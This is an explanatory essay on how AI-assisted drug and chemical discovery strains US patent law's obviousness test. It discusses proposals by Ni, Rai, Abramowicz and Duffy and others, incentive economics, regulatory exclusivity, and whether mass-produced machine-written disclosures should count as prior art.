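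A low bar at least gives companies patents that help pay for trials. It does more harm when they patent minor variations of a drug they already sell. In the United States, a company can file continuation applications, which make further claims based on an earlier application and keep its filing date. Ni worries that companies will use AI to find molecules similar to a patented one and claim those too, making it harder for generic manufacturers to enter the market. A low bar could allow these claims, because the variants might not be obvious to a skilled person without AI.

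The same rule can lead to both untested medicines and undeserved patents, because a start-up's patents based on public data are easier to challenge than a large company's patents based on private data. Ni does not estimate which error is more common. He warns against proposals, including one by Haque and colleagues, to count specialised private training data in favour of a patent, because companies would then have even less reason to share that data.

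### Ni's test of commercial viability

Ni concludes that obviousness is the wrong test for AI-designed drugs. Once AI drug-design tools are widespread and very advanced, he would replace it with "inventive commercial viability", which would require a molecule to be technically inventive and have a realistic prospect of becoming a medicine.

The FDA would do much of the assessment. It would offer faster review to companies that disclose their model's design, training data and training method. The agency would use laboratory tests and computer models to assess the molecule's safety and likely effect, and would compare it with similar compounds in its own records. The company would then apply to begin human trials, and the FDA must decide on the application within 30 days. Permission would count as evidence of commercial viability. The FDA would send selected findings to the USPTO, which would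 make the final decision on the patent.

Ni chooses the FDA because it has more expertise in medicines and because companies already tell it more. They try to persuade the FDA with as much data as possible, but have reason to tell the USPTO as little as they can. The FDA must also keep trade secrets confidential, whereas the USPTO normally has to publish information that bears on patentability. Ni notes that the FDA may share confidential information with other agencies, and that Congress could add an exemption to the USPTO's duty to publish.

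One advantage of the idea is that it focuses on the expensive part of the work. But when the FDA permits trials to start, it is mainly deciding whether a drug is safe enough to test in people. That permission is weak evidence that the drug will reach the market, since 88 percent of candidates fail after that point.

The proposal also still requires someone to decide the hard question of whether the molecule is inventive. Ni leaves the USPTO to rely on the FDA's view or develop its own benchmarks. If the FDA compares the molecule with confidential compounds in its files, a company could lose a patent because of a rival's secret compound it had no way of knowing about. If the FDA uses only public compounds, the comparison will be quite close to the one examiners make today.

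Timing is another difficulty. Companies have generally applied for permission to start trials several years after filing for a patent, according to Rai, and young companies use early patents to attract investors. Under Ni's test, a start-up might have to pay for most of its preclinical work before it knew whether it could get a patent.

Ni criticises Reinbold's standard because it depends on how someone made the invention, but his own special route for AI-designed drugs has a similar problem. Two companies could submit the same molecule and face different tests because only one used AI. Congress could change section 103, but TRIPS, the main international treaty on intellectual property, also restricts discrimination between fields of technology. Ni accepts that his proposal is an expedient and would not make companies share their data with one another.

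### Four patents out of 135

Any test that takes account of AI requires some knowledge of how inventors use it, and drug patents contain very little information about this. From 508 companies in a commercial database, Rai used marketing material to pick out those that seemed to rely on AI alone to find drugs. She added others from an earlier review, for a total of 40 "AI-native" companies. By December 2023 they held 135 American patents on the results of their drug research, such as molecules and ways of using them, but only four of these patents mentioned AI.

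Insilico is one of her examples. Its patent does not explain how PandaOmics found the target or how Chemistry42 designed the molecule, but the paper by Ren and colleagues explains both in about two pages.

Drug patents rarely describe how the drug was discovered, which partly explains why the AI-native companies disclosed so little about their use of AI. Rai also read 50 randomly chosen drug patents and found mostly brief mentions of the older molecules that chemists had altered. The AI-native companies gave even less detail. Some of her 40 companies may also have exaggerated their use of AI to impress investors, in which case they had less to disclose.

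Companies have good legal reasons not to disclose how they used AI. If they disclose it, a challenger may argue that no human invented the molecule or that anyone with the same software would have found it. Several AI-native companies told the USPTO that section 103 makes the method of discovery irrelevant, and they feared that examiners would think an invention obvious once they knew how it was found. But silence offers limited protection because, as Rai notes, a competitor accused of infringement can read the company's publicity and raise the same arguments in court.

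Rai is also concerned about how well these companies test their molecules. Her related study with Janet Freilich covered 116 AI-native companies. According to Duke Law School's *AI is flooding the zone with patents* (2025), 23 percent of them tested on animals before obtaining a patent, against 47 percent of comparable traditional companies. Many of these patents therefore cover molecules about which little is known. The difference doesn't prove that the molecules are worse, since young companies have less money for animal tests and some may rely on computer predictions instead.

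### Should disclosure be compulsory?

Truong proposes requiring patent applicants to disclose their use of AI, which would help examiners see which tools are ordinary. Truong thinks the USPTO needs no new law for this, because its rules already let it demand information reasonably necessary to decide whether an invention is patentable.

Ni accepts that the power exists but points out that the Office rarely uses it this way. When the Office declined to add a general duty in May 2024, its director, Kathi Vidal, explained that AI's contribution would become harder to identify as people built on one another's AI-assisted inventions.

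Ni's objection about confidentiality is especially serious for drugs, because the model often doesn't belong to the applicant. Ni cites a market report that found more than 900 partnerships between 91 large drug companies and AI drug-discovery firms, and the contracts usually forbid disclosing how the models work. A drug company might be willing to reveal those details in exchange for a valuable patent but not be allowed to.

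Two former USPTO directors, Andrei Iancu and David Kappos, have warned that researchers refine their requests to a model many times, and that recording every step would waste their time and the examiner's. This is a good argument against requiring complete records, but a much weaker one against requiring a short statement of what kind of model a company used and for what. Such a statement would give Truong most of the evidence about common tools. It would not show how well the models worked, so examiners would still have to judge what an ordinary researcher could have found with them.

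Applicants would still be supplying evidence against themselves. Tabrez Ebrahim has suggested rewarding voluntary disclosure with faster examination and lower fees. That seems unlikely to persuade a drug company, for which the risk of losing the patent matters far more than the fees.

### Rai's safe harbour for careful work

Rai proposes a more valuable reward for applicants who disclose careful use of AI. They would get a safe harbour that protects them against later claims that the invention was obvious or had no human inventor. In return, they would have to meet a stricter version of the existing rule that an invention must be useful. They could do so with test results, sound reasoning or a reliable method of discovery, as long as an ordinary scientist would find the invention credible.

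She thinks Insilico could have met this standard without animal tests, using the two-page account in its paper and the laboratory tests already in its patent. Smaller companies could also use public models that the FDA is developing to predict toxicity.

To protect inventorship, an examiner who was satisfied with the human contribution would put a statement on record, and courts would treat it as a safe harbour. Rai says less about how the protection against obviousness would work. She argues that a description of the process may show people and machines working together in ways that were not obvious, and she wants to stop challengers from misusing the description to make the result look easy.

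Rai is also less worried about obviousness than many others. Serious drug research normally involves some private data or skill, which can't be used to show that an invention is obvious if the applicant files before marketing it. This rule reassures Rai, whereas Ni fears it will lead to undeserved patents. Rai expects obviousness to become a critical problem only when general AI models can give scientifically reliable answers to general questions. Models have improved considerably since she wrote, but biologists still have to check their answers in the laboratory.

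The main weakness of her safe harbour is that a reliable result can still be obvious. Suppose every public model ranks the same molecule first, and one company tests it thoroughly. The company's work is valuable and expensive, but the molecule is no less obvious than before. If the safe harbour protects a patent on the molecule, it rewards the testing. That may be sensible, but section 103 is about whether the invention is obvious. If the safe harbour doesn't protect the patent, it doesn't help where Roin's problem is most serious.

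The USPTO could not create such protection alone, because its guidance does not bind the courts. Rai hopes judges will adopt most of the changes without new legislation. They might accept a statement about inventorship as useful evidence, but upholding a patent on an obvious molecule because the applicant had tested it well would be a larger step.

### Exclusivity that starts with approval

Lawmakers can also reward testing directly. After the FDA approves a new small-molecule drug, it generally waits five years before accepting generic applications that rely on the original trials. Biological drugs, such as antibodies, get twelve years of protection. To qualify, a company has to produce the expensive evidence that its drug works, but it doesn't have to show that the molecule was non-obvious.

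Long trials do less damage to this protection than to a patent, because it starts when the drug is approved, while a patent's term is counted from filing. If the FDA approved rentosertib in 2030, a patent filed in 2019 would have about nine years left, before any extension, and regulatory exclusivity would last five years, until 2035. If approval took until 2034, the patent would have only about five years left, but the exclusivity would still last five years.

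A competitor may still run its own trials of the same molecule. It would already know that the drug works, but it would have to pay for the trials, so this is less of a threat than copying. Five years may also be too short to recover the cost of a large programme, and the behaviour Roin documented suggests that companies often think so. He proposed a long period of exclusivity administered by the FDA. Rai sees such protection as a possible replacement for patents once AI makes reliable inventions obvious.

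Longer exclusivity would also have drawbacks. Patients and insurers would pay higher prices for longer, including for drugs that companies would have developed anyway. Congress would have to choose a period without knowing exactly how long each drug needs. Courts face a similar difficulty when deciding which inventions need a patent. A start-up would not receive exclusivity until its drug was approved, whereas it can show investors a patent many years earlier. It could still tell them about the exclusivity that a successful drug would receive.

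Industry commentators still worry about patents. In October 2026, Quinn warned in *The Patent Disclosure Trap* that AI could help produce new medicines while weakening the economic basis for discovering them. Roin's work makes this a serious concern, but there is little sign so far of such weakening. Neither Ni nor Rai cites a drug that lost its patent because AI had made it obvious. Rai reports a 2024 review that counted 67 ongoing clinical trials of drugs from AI-native companies, and rentosertib has since reached phase III.

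These drugs only partly test the warning, because their developers filed for patents when AI tools were weaker and less common. If courts take account of current tools, they will assess applications filed in 2026 against a more capable skilled person. Judging by rentosertib, the drugs in those applications may not reach phase III until about 2033. By then, companies may have dropped other drugs, without announcing it, because they did not expect to be able to protect them with patents.

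## Granting patents only where the invention needed the incentive

Under the proposals so far, whether an invention can be patented depends on what a skilled person could have found. That works badly for drugs, because a molecule can be easy to find and still need a patent before anyone will pay for the trials. *The Inducement Standard of Patentability* (Abramowicz and Duffy, 2011) instead proposes refusing a patent when the invention would have appeared about as soon even if nobody could patent it. Granting the patent would make the public pay higher prices for years for something it would have got anyway. The paper was written long before today's AI models, but its argument depends on the cost of inventing, which the models are changing.

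### A sentence in Graham

The idea comes from Graham, where the Supreme Court described the problem behind the obviousness rule as how to pick out inventions that "would not be disclosed or devised but for the inducement of a patent". Lawyers often quote the sentence, but courts rarely apply it. Abramowicz and Duffy searched the Federal Circuit's decisions from 1982 to early 2010 and found at most six that had used economic analysis to decide obviousness. In 2003 the Federal Trade Commission, summarising testimony from lawyers and economists, called the standard right in theory but impossible to administer. A 2011 post on the patent blog Written Description welcomed Abramowicz and Duffy's article but said they were probably stretching the quotation.

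Section 103 doesn't mention incentives, so Abramowicz and Duffy interpret its wording to include them. They read "obvious" as "easily discovered", which lets a judge consider what the discovery would cost, and "person" as including a company. They also read "ordinary skill" as the skill that would exist in a field without patents. Drug companies hire highly creative chemists because patents pay for them. If courts measured ordinary skill by those chemists, the companies' investment in them would make their inventions harder to patent. Under Abramowicz and Duffy's reading, the standard would instead be a chemist at something like a generic drug maker, which needs some chemists to keep production running. In software, the level of ordinary skill would stay high even without patents, because copyright also protects programs and gives firms a reason to hire good programmers.

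The same reading could help decide which AI tools the skilled person is assumed to have. Developers of general models earn money from many customers who will never file for a patent, so these models would presumably exist without patents, and the skilled person would have one. The skilled person might not have a model that a drug company built to find patentable molecules.

A court that considers the cost of research will also view a large number of candidates differently. In *In re Deuel* (1995), the Federal Circuit found a DNA sequence non-obvious because an enormous number of sequences could have encoded the same known protein. The USPTO had pointed out that standard screening would find the right one in a few weeks at worst. Abramowicz and Duffy call the decision, which the court abandoned in *Kubin*, terrible policy. By their reasoning, choosing among ten candidates can be harder than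 searching through billions if the search is inexpensive and each of the ten takes years to test.

### What the invention costs and what it earns

Four quantities show when an invention needs a patent:

- *I* is the cost of finding the invention.
- *D* is the cost of developing it into a product, including failed attempts.
- *L* is the profit from lead time alone, earned before rivals catch up.
- *V* is the profit with a patent.

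Both profits are estimates made in advance, before subtracting *I* and *D*. The invention needs a patent only when

*L* < *I* + *D* ≤ *V*

If *L* covers both costs, somebody will make the invention without a patent, and if even *V* doesn't cover them, a patent won't help. The examples below use hypothetical figures, in millions of dollars, and assume that AI cuts the cost of finding an invention to a tenth.

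| | *I* | *D* | *I* + *D* | *L* | Does the invention need a patent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, before AI | 10 | 2 | 12 | 6 | Yes, if *V* is at least 12 |
| Software, with AI | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | No |
| Drug, before AI | 50 | 500 | 550 | 100 | Yes, if *V* is at least 550 |
| Drug, with AI | 5 | 500 | 505 | 100 | Yes, if *V* is at least 505 |

The software stops needing a patent once *I* falls to 4, because the revenue from lead time then covers all its costs. For the drug, development alone costs more than lead time brings in, so it would need a patent even if finding it cost nothing. AI may increase the number of drugs for which patents matter. If *V* is 520, no company would have developed the drug before AI, even with a patent. With AI, a company would develop it, but only with a patent.

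The software example leaves out that rivals can use the same AI to copy a program faster, which reduces *L*. If *L* falls from 6 to 2, lead time no longer covers the cost of 3, and the software needs a patent again. Cheaper invention therefore weakens the case for patents only if lead time doesn't shrink just as quickly.

Abramowicz and Duffy leave the profits from secrecy out of *L*, because the sentence in Graham covers inventions that nobody would have *disclosed* without a patent. A company that could profit from a new process by keeping it secret may still patent it, since the public gains the disclosure. They admit that this works badly when several firms have independently found the same secret. A patent would stop the others from using what they already know, and publication would teach the industry little.

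### How much sooner?

Most inventions would eventually be made without patents, and almost any patent might bring an invention about a day sooner. Abramowicz and Duffy therefore ask whether the prospect of a patent brings the invention about substantially sooner, by a number of years they don't specify.

Judge Richard Posner had tried something similar in *Roberts v. Sears, Roebuck* (1983), a dispute over a wrench that releases its socket at the push of a button. Posner thought the patent was invalid because somebody would have made the wrench anyway, and "about as soon". The full appeals court threw out both his decision and his test. Abramowicz and Duffy like Posner's question but think he answered it wrongly. Peter Roberts designed the wrench in 1963, 35 years after the earlier patent that supposedly contained all the essential elements, which suggests that the improvement was not about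 to appear without him.

To estimate how much sooner a patent brings about an invention, they assume that competition pushes firms to invent as soon as the expected profit covers the cost. A patent raises the expected profit, so firms invent sooner. How much sooner depends on how fast the cost is falling.

| Yearly fall in the cost of inventing | Profit without a patent | How much earlier the invention comes with a patent |
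|---|---|---|
| None | Two years' worth | 50 years |
| 6 percent | Two years' worth | About 20 years |
| 6 percent | Five years' worth | About 12 years |
| 20 percent | Two years' worth | About 8 years |
| 95 percent | Two years' worth | A few months |

They assume a patent worth twenty years of profits, an interest rate of 6 percent and a market that grows by 4 percent a year. A short formula gives nearly the same results:

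*T* = ln(*V*/*L*) / (*g* + *c*)

Here *T* is the number of years gained, *g* is the growth rate of the market and *c* is the rate at which the cost falls, both compounded continuously. With two years of profits from lead time, *V* is about 8.4 times *L*. When the cost collapses, *c* is very large, so even a very valuable patent gains little time.

The relevant cost includes development. In the examples above, AI cuts the total cost by 75 percent for the software but by only 8 percent for the drug. If these costs fell by the same percentages every year, and *V* were again 8.4 times *L*, a patent would bring the software forward by about eighteen months and the drug by about seventeen years.

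Falling costs may also make a patent race wasteful. Abramowicz and Duffy warn that several firms may each spend heavily to produce an invention a few months before it would have appeared anyway.

### What an examiner or judge would look at

Abramowicz and Duffy would assume the skilled person has some business sense. The examiner would then consider whether that person would have thought the experiments obviously worth doing without any prospect of a patent or a trade secret. This would not require calculating logarithms for each application. Abramowicz and Duffy compare the test to negligence law, where judges decide what care a reasonable person would take and seldom need an economist.

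A high expected cost of experiments could also support a patent, as could rejections from investors or internal memos expressing doubt about the project. Commercial success supports a patent only if it was unexpected, because firms need less encouragement to pursue a product that everyone expects to sell. A sudden rise in demand weighs against a patent. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, for example, many people had a new reason to invent security products, so the lack of earlier inventions didn't show that the work was hard.

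Under the proposal, the arrival of a new research tool shortly before the invention also suggests obviousness. If the seal maker's AI model came out six months before her application, its arrival could explain why nobody had found the seal earlier. But developers now release models so often that a challenger could point to a recent one in almost every case. The evidence would be useful only if it showed that the new model made the particular problem cheaper to solve.

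Abramowicz and Duffy are also more cautious than the USPTO's manual about treating near-simultaneous invention as evidence of obviousness, because it may only show that several companies were racing for a patent. They would give it much more weight if one of the companies had no interest in patents and didn't plan to keep the invention secret.

A critic could object that the cost of an invention is irrelevant under the last sentence of section 103, which requires examiners to disregard how the invention was made. Proponents of the standard reply that this sentence covers what the actual inventor did, while their standard considers what anyone would have expected the work to cost. The standard therefore doesn't penalise an inventor who got lucky and solved an expensive-looking problem in an afternoon.

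Robert Merges, a patent scholar, worried that few patents would survive such a test because few industries regard patents as essential. Abramowicz and Duffy reply that patents can speed up inventions even in industries that would manage without them. They still expect the test to invalidate a relatively high share of patents on software, business methods and financial instruments.

### When a stricter bar speeds up an industry

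The cost condition applies to each invention separately, but a new patent can also make an older one worthless. An inventor deciding whether to start a project must therefore consider how soon someone else's patent might end the profits. *Patentability, Industry Structure, and Innovation* (Hunt, 2001) models this in an industry where firms compete to make successive improvements.

At any time, one firm holds the latest patented improvement and earns all the profits. The others decide whether to pay for a laboratory and how hard to search. Each discovery improves the product by a random amount. If the improvement is large enough to patent, its inventor replaces the leader. Otherwise, everyone may use it for free and the leader stays.

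Raising the bar for a patent has two opposite effects on the reward for research. Firms lose patents on small improvements, which lowers it. But a leader keeps its position for longer, because fewer discoveries can displace it, which raises it. When the bar is very low, the lost patents are worth little, so the second effect is stronger and more firms set up laboratories. When the bar is already high, raising it further loses firms valuable patents and drives some away. The industry innovates fastest when the bar is somewhere in between. In the model, each firm's research effort stays the same, and only the number of firms changes.

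Hunt finds that this height is greater in industries where innovation is naturally fast. Leaders in such industries don't last long, so the extra time at the top comes soon and is worth more today. A simplified calculation with an interest rate of 5 percent shows the effect. Suppose a stricter bar excludes the smallest fifth of the discoveries that used to qualify, and the rest are 10 percent larger on average.

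| | Fast industry | Slow industry |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between patents, old bar | 1 year | 20 years |
| Average time between patents, new bar | 1.25 years | 25 years |
| Value today of the leader's position, in years of profit, old bar | 0.95 | 10.0 |
| The same, new bar | 1.18 | 11.1 |
| Change in the expected reward for a discovery | Up 9 percent | Down 2 percent |

The last row gives the combined effect of the lower chance of a patent, the larger average improvement and the longer time at the top, before any firm enters or leaves. The same change in the law would attract laboratories to the fast industry and drive them out of the slow one. Hunt therefore regards a single standard for all industries as a kind of industrial policy, whether or not anyone intends it.

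In the model, a higher bar is better if AI makes research more productive in every industry, and a lower bar is better if laboratories are expensive to set up. Hunt suggests raising the bar for any economy-wide rise in research productivity, but warns that if only one industry benefits, raising the common bar could slow innovation in the others.

How far this applies to AI-assisted invention is uncertain. Hunt assumes that rivals can copy any discovery immediately and for free, so inventors in the model get no benefit from lead time or secrecy. The model also includes no separate cost for clinical trials. Hunt's bar depends on how much better the product becomes, whereas the legal test depends on how easily a skilled person could have found the improvement. A seal that lasts five times as long would clear Hunt's bar even if an AI model suggested it in a minute. Hunt's model supports the claim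 that a higher bar need not reduce innovation, but a court can't use it to decide how high to set the bar for a particular technology.

The obviousness test already varies by field, because it refers to ordinary skill in the relevant art. If workers in fast-moving fields adopt AI first, the standard will rise there first, roughly as Hunt recommends. Drug research is the difficult exception, since chemists may adopt AI quickly while trials remain as slow and expensive as before.

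### Cheap to find, expensive to bring to market

De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman (2024), in *AI-Generated Inventions*, consider the extreme case of a machine that invents on its own at no cost. In the symbols above, *I* is zero, so a patent can matter only if development costs more than lead time brings in. They are uncertain whether the usual argument for patents, as a reward for inventing, applies in this case, because machines need no encouragement to invent but somebody has to pay to build them. They think a stronger argument for patents is that most inventions still need design work, testing, factories and a sales effort, which a company may not pay for if rivals can copy the result.

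Their main evidence comes from American research funded by the government. Before 1980, the government usually kept the patents on such inventions and let any company use them, but gave none exclusive rights. According to an official report they cite, companies had licensed fewer than 5 percent of the 28,000 patents that federal agencies held, compared with 25 to 30 percent of patents where the government had let companies keep the rights. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 allowed universities to patent federally funded inventions and license them exclusively, and they went on to patent more and earn more from licensing.

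The comparison suggests that a free invention can go unused, but it probably exaggerates the effect, because companies were presumably keenest to keep the rights to inventions they already planned to use. Higher licensing income after 1980 also doesn't prove that more inventions reached the public, since universities could then charge for inventions that companies might otherwise have used for free.

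Patents may also help inventions reach companies that can develop them. An inventor who reveals a secret to a possible buyer risks losing it, but a patent lets both sides talk openly. By one estimate that de Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman cite, 12 to 16 percent of American patents change hands at some point. They expect such trade to matter more if some companies specialise in running invention machines and others in making products. A company that does both would have less need to trade patents.

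De Rassenfosse (2026), in *Patents after the Invention Machine*, puts more emphasis on the cost to the public. When AI can produce candidate inventions cheaply and in large numbers, patents may become windfalls for inventions that would have appeared anyway. De Rassenfosse therefore thinks the main question is whether society should encourage these inventions through patents at all, rather than whether a machine can be an inventor. Any reform would still have to preserve incentives in industries such as pharmaceuticals and biotechnology, where bringing an idea to market remains expensive.

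Even when an invention needs a patent, the first applicant may be the wrong company to hold it. In the drug example, finding the molecule accounts for only 5 million of the 505 million. A company could run a model overnight, patent a thousand molecules and wait for others to discover which one is worth testing. Anyone who wants to fund the trials must first pay the patent holder, and may decide not to run them.

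Abramowicz and Duffy call patents of this sort speculative. They imagine someone claiming software that chooses the order in which a robot folds laundry, before such robots exist. They would have the examiner assume that the robots are already on sale and ask whether a skilled person would then write the software without a patent. More generally, they oppose patents where the inventor's contribution is a tiny part of the work needed to bring the product to market and the patent doesn't get it there sooner. They wouldn't require an applicant to sell a product first, because that would discourage early inventors and firms that license their work.

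De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman consider a more radical solution as a thought experiment. If anyone could identify every useful molecule at almost no cost, it would make little sense to give the rights to whoever filed first. The government could instead auction the right to develop each molecule, as it auctions radio frequencies. An auction would give the right to a company that expects to profit from it, but the winner might still not develop the molecule unless the rules required it to start trials.

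### Whose costs count?

The cost condition is hard to apply. Applicants know their costs far better than examiners do, and they gain by overstating them. Even for medicines, which economists have studied for decades, the highest estimate of development cost that Ni cites is about fourteen times the lowest. Lead-time profit is even harder to estimate, because a company with a patent never finds out what it would have earned without one.

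AI adds another problem, because many inventions can share one cost. Suppose a company spends 1,000 million on a machine that then produces 500 inventions at almost no further cost. Each invention costs 2 million if the court includes a share of the machine's cost, and almost nothing if it doesn't. If *D* is 2 and *L* is 3.5, the invention needs a patent only if the court includes that share. The court can't determine from the invention itself whether to include it.

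Whether to count the cost of building the machine should probably depend on why the company built it. A frontier developer that sells its model to the public earns money from it with or without patents on the model's inventions, so only the extra cost of each invention should count. If a company built a specialised machine solely to produce inventions, refusing to count its cost might discourage companies from building more. De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman don't settle whether such machines would exist without patents on their output, but they expect patents on every invention to become an excessive reward at some point.

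Abramowicz and Duffy accept that the standard is imprecise, but point out that the present test does not define how obvious an invention has to be either. That is a fair reply when the inventions differ greatly in cost, as a two-week search and a ten-year trial programme do. For inventions in between, judges would have to guess what the market would have done without the patent, and the hindsight that already affects judgments of obviousness could affect those guesses too.

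### Separate rules for industries or for AI

Lawmakers could avoid these estimates by deciding whether to allow patents for whole categories of invention. Justice Stephen Breyer suggested something similar at the hearing in *Bilski v. Kappos* (2010), where the Supreme Court considered whether business methods could be patented. He then joined an opinion arguing that most business-method innovations would happen without patents, but the majority refused to exclude business methods as a class. Abramowicz and Duffy also prefer to judge each invention, because even a field where most inventions don't need patents may include some expensive projects that do.

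In theory, de Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman would support different patents for different kinds of invention, including those made by AI, but they expect problems in practice. When the USPTO introduced a second review for business-method applications in 2000, applicants began drafting their applications to fall outside the category. If using AI led to a weaker patent, applicants would have the same reason to hide it. Congress would also have to write the categories, and the companies seeking special treatment would have far more to gain from lobbying than any member of the public would have from resisting it. Different rights could also distort research by pushing a company to hire pharmacologists when AI would do the work better, or the reverse. The TRIPS treaty also limits how much lawmakers could vary patent rights between kinds of invention.

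They suggest an optional route that avoids some of these problems. A company could ask the patent office to certify that its machine reliably produces inventions worth patenting. Later inventions from that machine would get patents quickly, but perhaps for a shorter time or with a duty to license them on fair terms. Since the company would choose between this route and ordinary examination, nobody would have to decide what counts as AI. But a certified machine might stop producing non-obvious inventions as soon as competitors bought a similar one, so the office would have to keep comparing the machine with the tools in ordinary use.

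Döttling, Emery and Zhao (2026), in *Intellectual Property Protection for AI-Generated Output*, examine a rule that does depend on the use of AI, a requirement of human input. Such requirements matter for inventorship and copyright, not obviousness. In their model, a firm chooses between AI and skilled people, and it gets protection based on an imperfect signal of how much the people contributed. This rule can lead firms to stop using AI altogether. If AI is cheap enough, however, the protection system may collapse, presumably because firms would rather give up protection than pay for people. It may also survive mainly as a subsidy for human work. The outcome depends on the signal's accuracy and how much society values having people do the work.

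The model also covers customers who prefer things made by people but can't be sure which things those are. They pay less for human work than it is worth to them, and firms make poor choices about how many people to employ. Protection can help by making it more believable that a firm used people, which raises what customers will pay and gives firms another reason to employ people. This effect probably matters more for novels than for pump seals. An obviousness test creates no such incentive to add people, because a seal that any manufacturer could have found with an AI model stays obvious even if the applicant had ten chemists work on it.

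## Mass-produced AI disclosures as prior art

AI can also make patents harder to get by adding to the prior art at almost no cost, even without making the skilled person any more capable. If a program had published a description of a pump seal containing additives A and B before the seal maker filed her application, she might lose her patent even if no ordinary worker would have thought of combining them.

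### Half a billion machine-made inventions

Alexander Reben, an artist and roboticist, has tried something like this since at least 2016. Through his website, All Prior Art, he aims to publish "all possible new prior art" so that nobody can patent it. Reben wanted to frustrate patent trolls, companies that make money by demanding payment for patents instead of making products. WGBH's *Can Silly Patents Help Fight Frivolous Lawsuits* (2016) reports that he hoped patent examiners would use the database.

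According to the Daily Dot, Reben's program takes random text from American patents, removes clutter such as references to drawings, and assembles the rest into new paragraphs. Each paragraph gets a time stamp and a unique identifier. Nutter's *Computer Generated Prior Art* puts the output at about 36,000 ideas a minute, nearly all of them gibberish. By March 2022 the project had published more than 570 million ideas, according to Holland & Knight (2022), or about eleven days of output at that speed. Reben admits that most of the inventions are nonsense, but expects a few valid ones among so many.

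A newer project, All the Patents, uses language-model technology to group existing patent claims by meaning and plans to publish every combination of them. Ten million claims would make about 50 trillion pairs.

No court or patent office appears to have refused or cancelled a patent because of text from either project. One reason may be that examiners don't search these projects. Daniel Nazer of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said in NPR's *Can Silly Patents Help Fight Frivolous Lawsuits* (2016) that examiners tend to search narrow sources such as technical journals. Holland & Knight nevertheless argued that Reben's text meets the legal requirements for prior art.

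### When a document counts against a patent

A document can defeat a patent claim in two ways, but only if it qualifies as prior art. If it alone discloses every element of the claim, the invention isn't new, and section 102 of the Patent Act rules out a patent. If it discloses only some elements, an examiner may combine it with other documents to show that the invention was obvious.

To count as prior art, a disclosure must have been accessible to the public, meaning that an interested worker in the field could have found it with reasonable diligence. Villasenor (2024), in *Ten Thousand AI Systems Typing on Keyboards*, explains how the Federal Circuit applied this test to the internet in *Blue Calypso v. Groupon* (2016). Groupon relied on a report that a graduate student had posted on a university web page. It could have shown that a search engine would have led people to the report, or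 that the page was a prominent forum for the technology, but it showed neither. An index must also be useful. In *In re Cronyn* (1989), the same court held that a library catalogue arranged only by title and author did not make documents accessible to someone searching by subject.

The document must also have been accessible before the filing date. Reben's time stamps record when the program created each paragraph, but they don't prove that anyone could find the paragraph then. Villasenor notes that Google often takes weeks to index a new page.

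Finally, the document must be *enabling*, meaning that a skilled person could make what it describes. IP CloseUp's *"All Prior Art" algorithm won't stop bad patents or actors* (2016) objected that Reben's project ignores this requirement. But USPTO examiners presume that a document is enabling, whether a person or a machine wrote it, and the applicant has to prove otherwise.

In *Agilent v. Synthego* (2025), a dispute over chemically modified guide molecules for CRISPR gene editing, the Federal Circuit showed how little an earlier document has to enable. The document was a patent application that the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred had abandoned. Agilent's lawyer, Mark Lemley, argued that Pioneer had thrown "everything at the wall" without showing which of an astronomical number of possibilities would work (Patently-O, *Should Abandoned Applications Be Presumed Enabling*, 2025). The court still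 upheld the cancellation of all the claims in Agilent's two patents. Nobody needs to have made the thing described (White & Case, *Federal Circuit reinforces standard for prior art enablement in CRISPR dispute*), and a document has to enable only one version of what the patent claims (Donovan, Sharmeen and Dowling, *Enablement Standard Insights From Fed. Circ. Agilent Ruling*, 2025). In December 2025 the Supreme Court asked for a response to Agilent's request for review.

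Patent applicants face a stricter rule. In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), the Supreme Court held a patent on a large class of antibodies invalid because Amgen had identified the structure of only 26, while the class might have included millions more. In *Agilent*, the Federal Circuit refused to apply that standard to earlier documents, according to Patently-O's *Federal Circuit Clarifies Enablement Standards* (2025). A machine-written text about millions of compounds could therefore contain far too little detail to support a patent on them all and still block other people's patents on many of them.

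Even a description of something that doesn't work can count as prior art for obviousness. Under the USPTO's manual, it counts "for all that it teaches". Suppose an AI-written page describes an impossible pump but mentions a seal containing A and a close chemical relative of B. An examiner could combine that page with a textbook showing that B and its relative behave alike. She would still have to explain why a skilled person would have replaced the relative with B and expected it to work, and a page full of errors gives that person little reason for confidence.

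Applicants can contest a bad reference, but this costs money, and examiners may not notice the problem. Stanford Law School's *Patent Disclosures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* reports that examiners have little time and often pay less attention to the quality of a disclosure than to novelty and obviousness. Ouellette, Victoria Fang and Nicholas Ouellette expect AI to cause more wrongful refusals based on machine-written documents that don't really disclose the invention. They suggest better training for examiners and reviews by outside experts, among other remedies, according to Stanford University's *Patent disclosures in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025).

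### A list of every pair

A computer working at the speed of Reben's program could list all 79,800 pairs of the seal maker's additives in just over two minutes. Suppose somebody publishes the list before she files, and each entry reads "a rubber pump seal containing" followed by the names of two additives.

If the list qualifies as prior art, her seal is probably not new. One entry names it, and a rubber manufacturer would almost certainly know how to mix in two additives. Her discovery that the seal lasts 5,000 hours with this pair probably wouldn't save a claim to the seal itself, because prior art doesn't have to state a use. Rai points out that a chemical structure in a long list can defeat a later patent even if nobody had ever made the chemical or known a use for it.

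Yet the list would not have helped anyone find the seal, because it doesn't show which pair is worth testing. A refusal under Abbott's test or the dated-model test at least suggests that others could have reached the invention with ordinary tools, but a refusal based on the list would not.

The damage could be much greater for drugs. Sterne Kessler's *Top 5 potential implications of AI generated prior art on patent law* (2024) warns that AI systems can generate vast lists of molecular variations, which may count as prior art. A company might then drop a molecule because it appeared in one of these lists, even though the list contained no evidence that the molecule was safe or effective.

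### Must a person have understood it?

Villasenor, a professor of law and engineering, argues, as he did in Senate testimony (Villasenor 2023), that huge AI-generated databases published to block patents should not count as "printed publications" under section 102. In his view, a paragraph is not meaningfully indexed if a worker could find it only through a very specific search that she would have no reason to try. He also thinks a prominent forum is a place where people publish honest attempts to advance their field, so a well-known site full of nonsense does not qualify.

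Villasenor's more fundamental reason is that the skilled person represents what people know. The law can reasonably presume that this person has read an obscure tent patent, because somebody wrote and understood it. He thinks it unreasonable to extend that presumption to text when there is no evidence that any human has grasped its significance.

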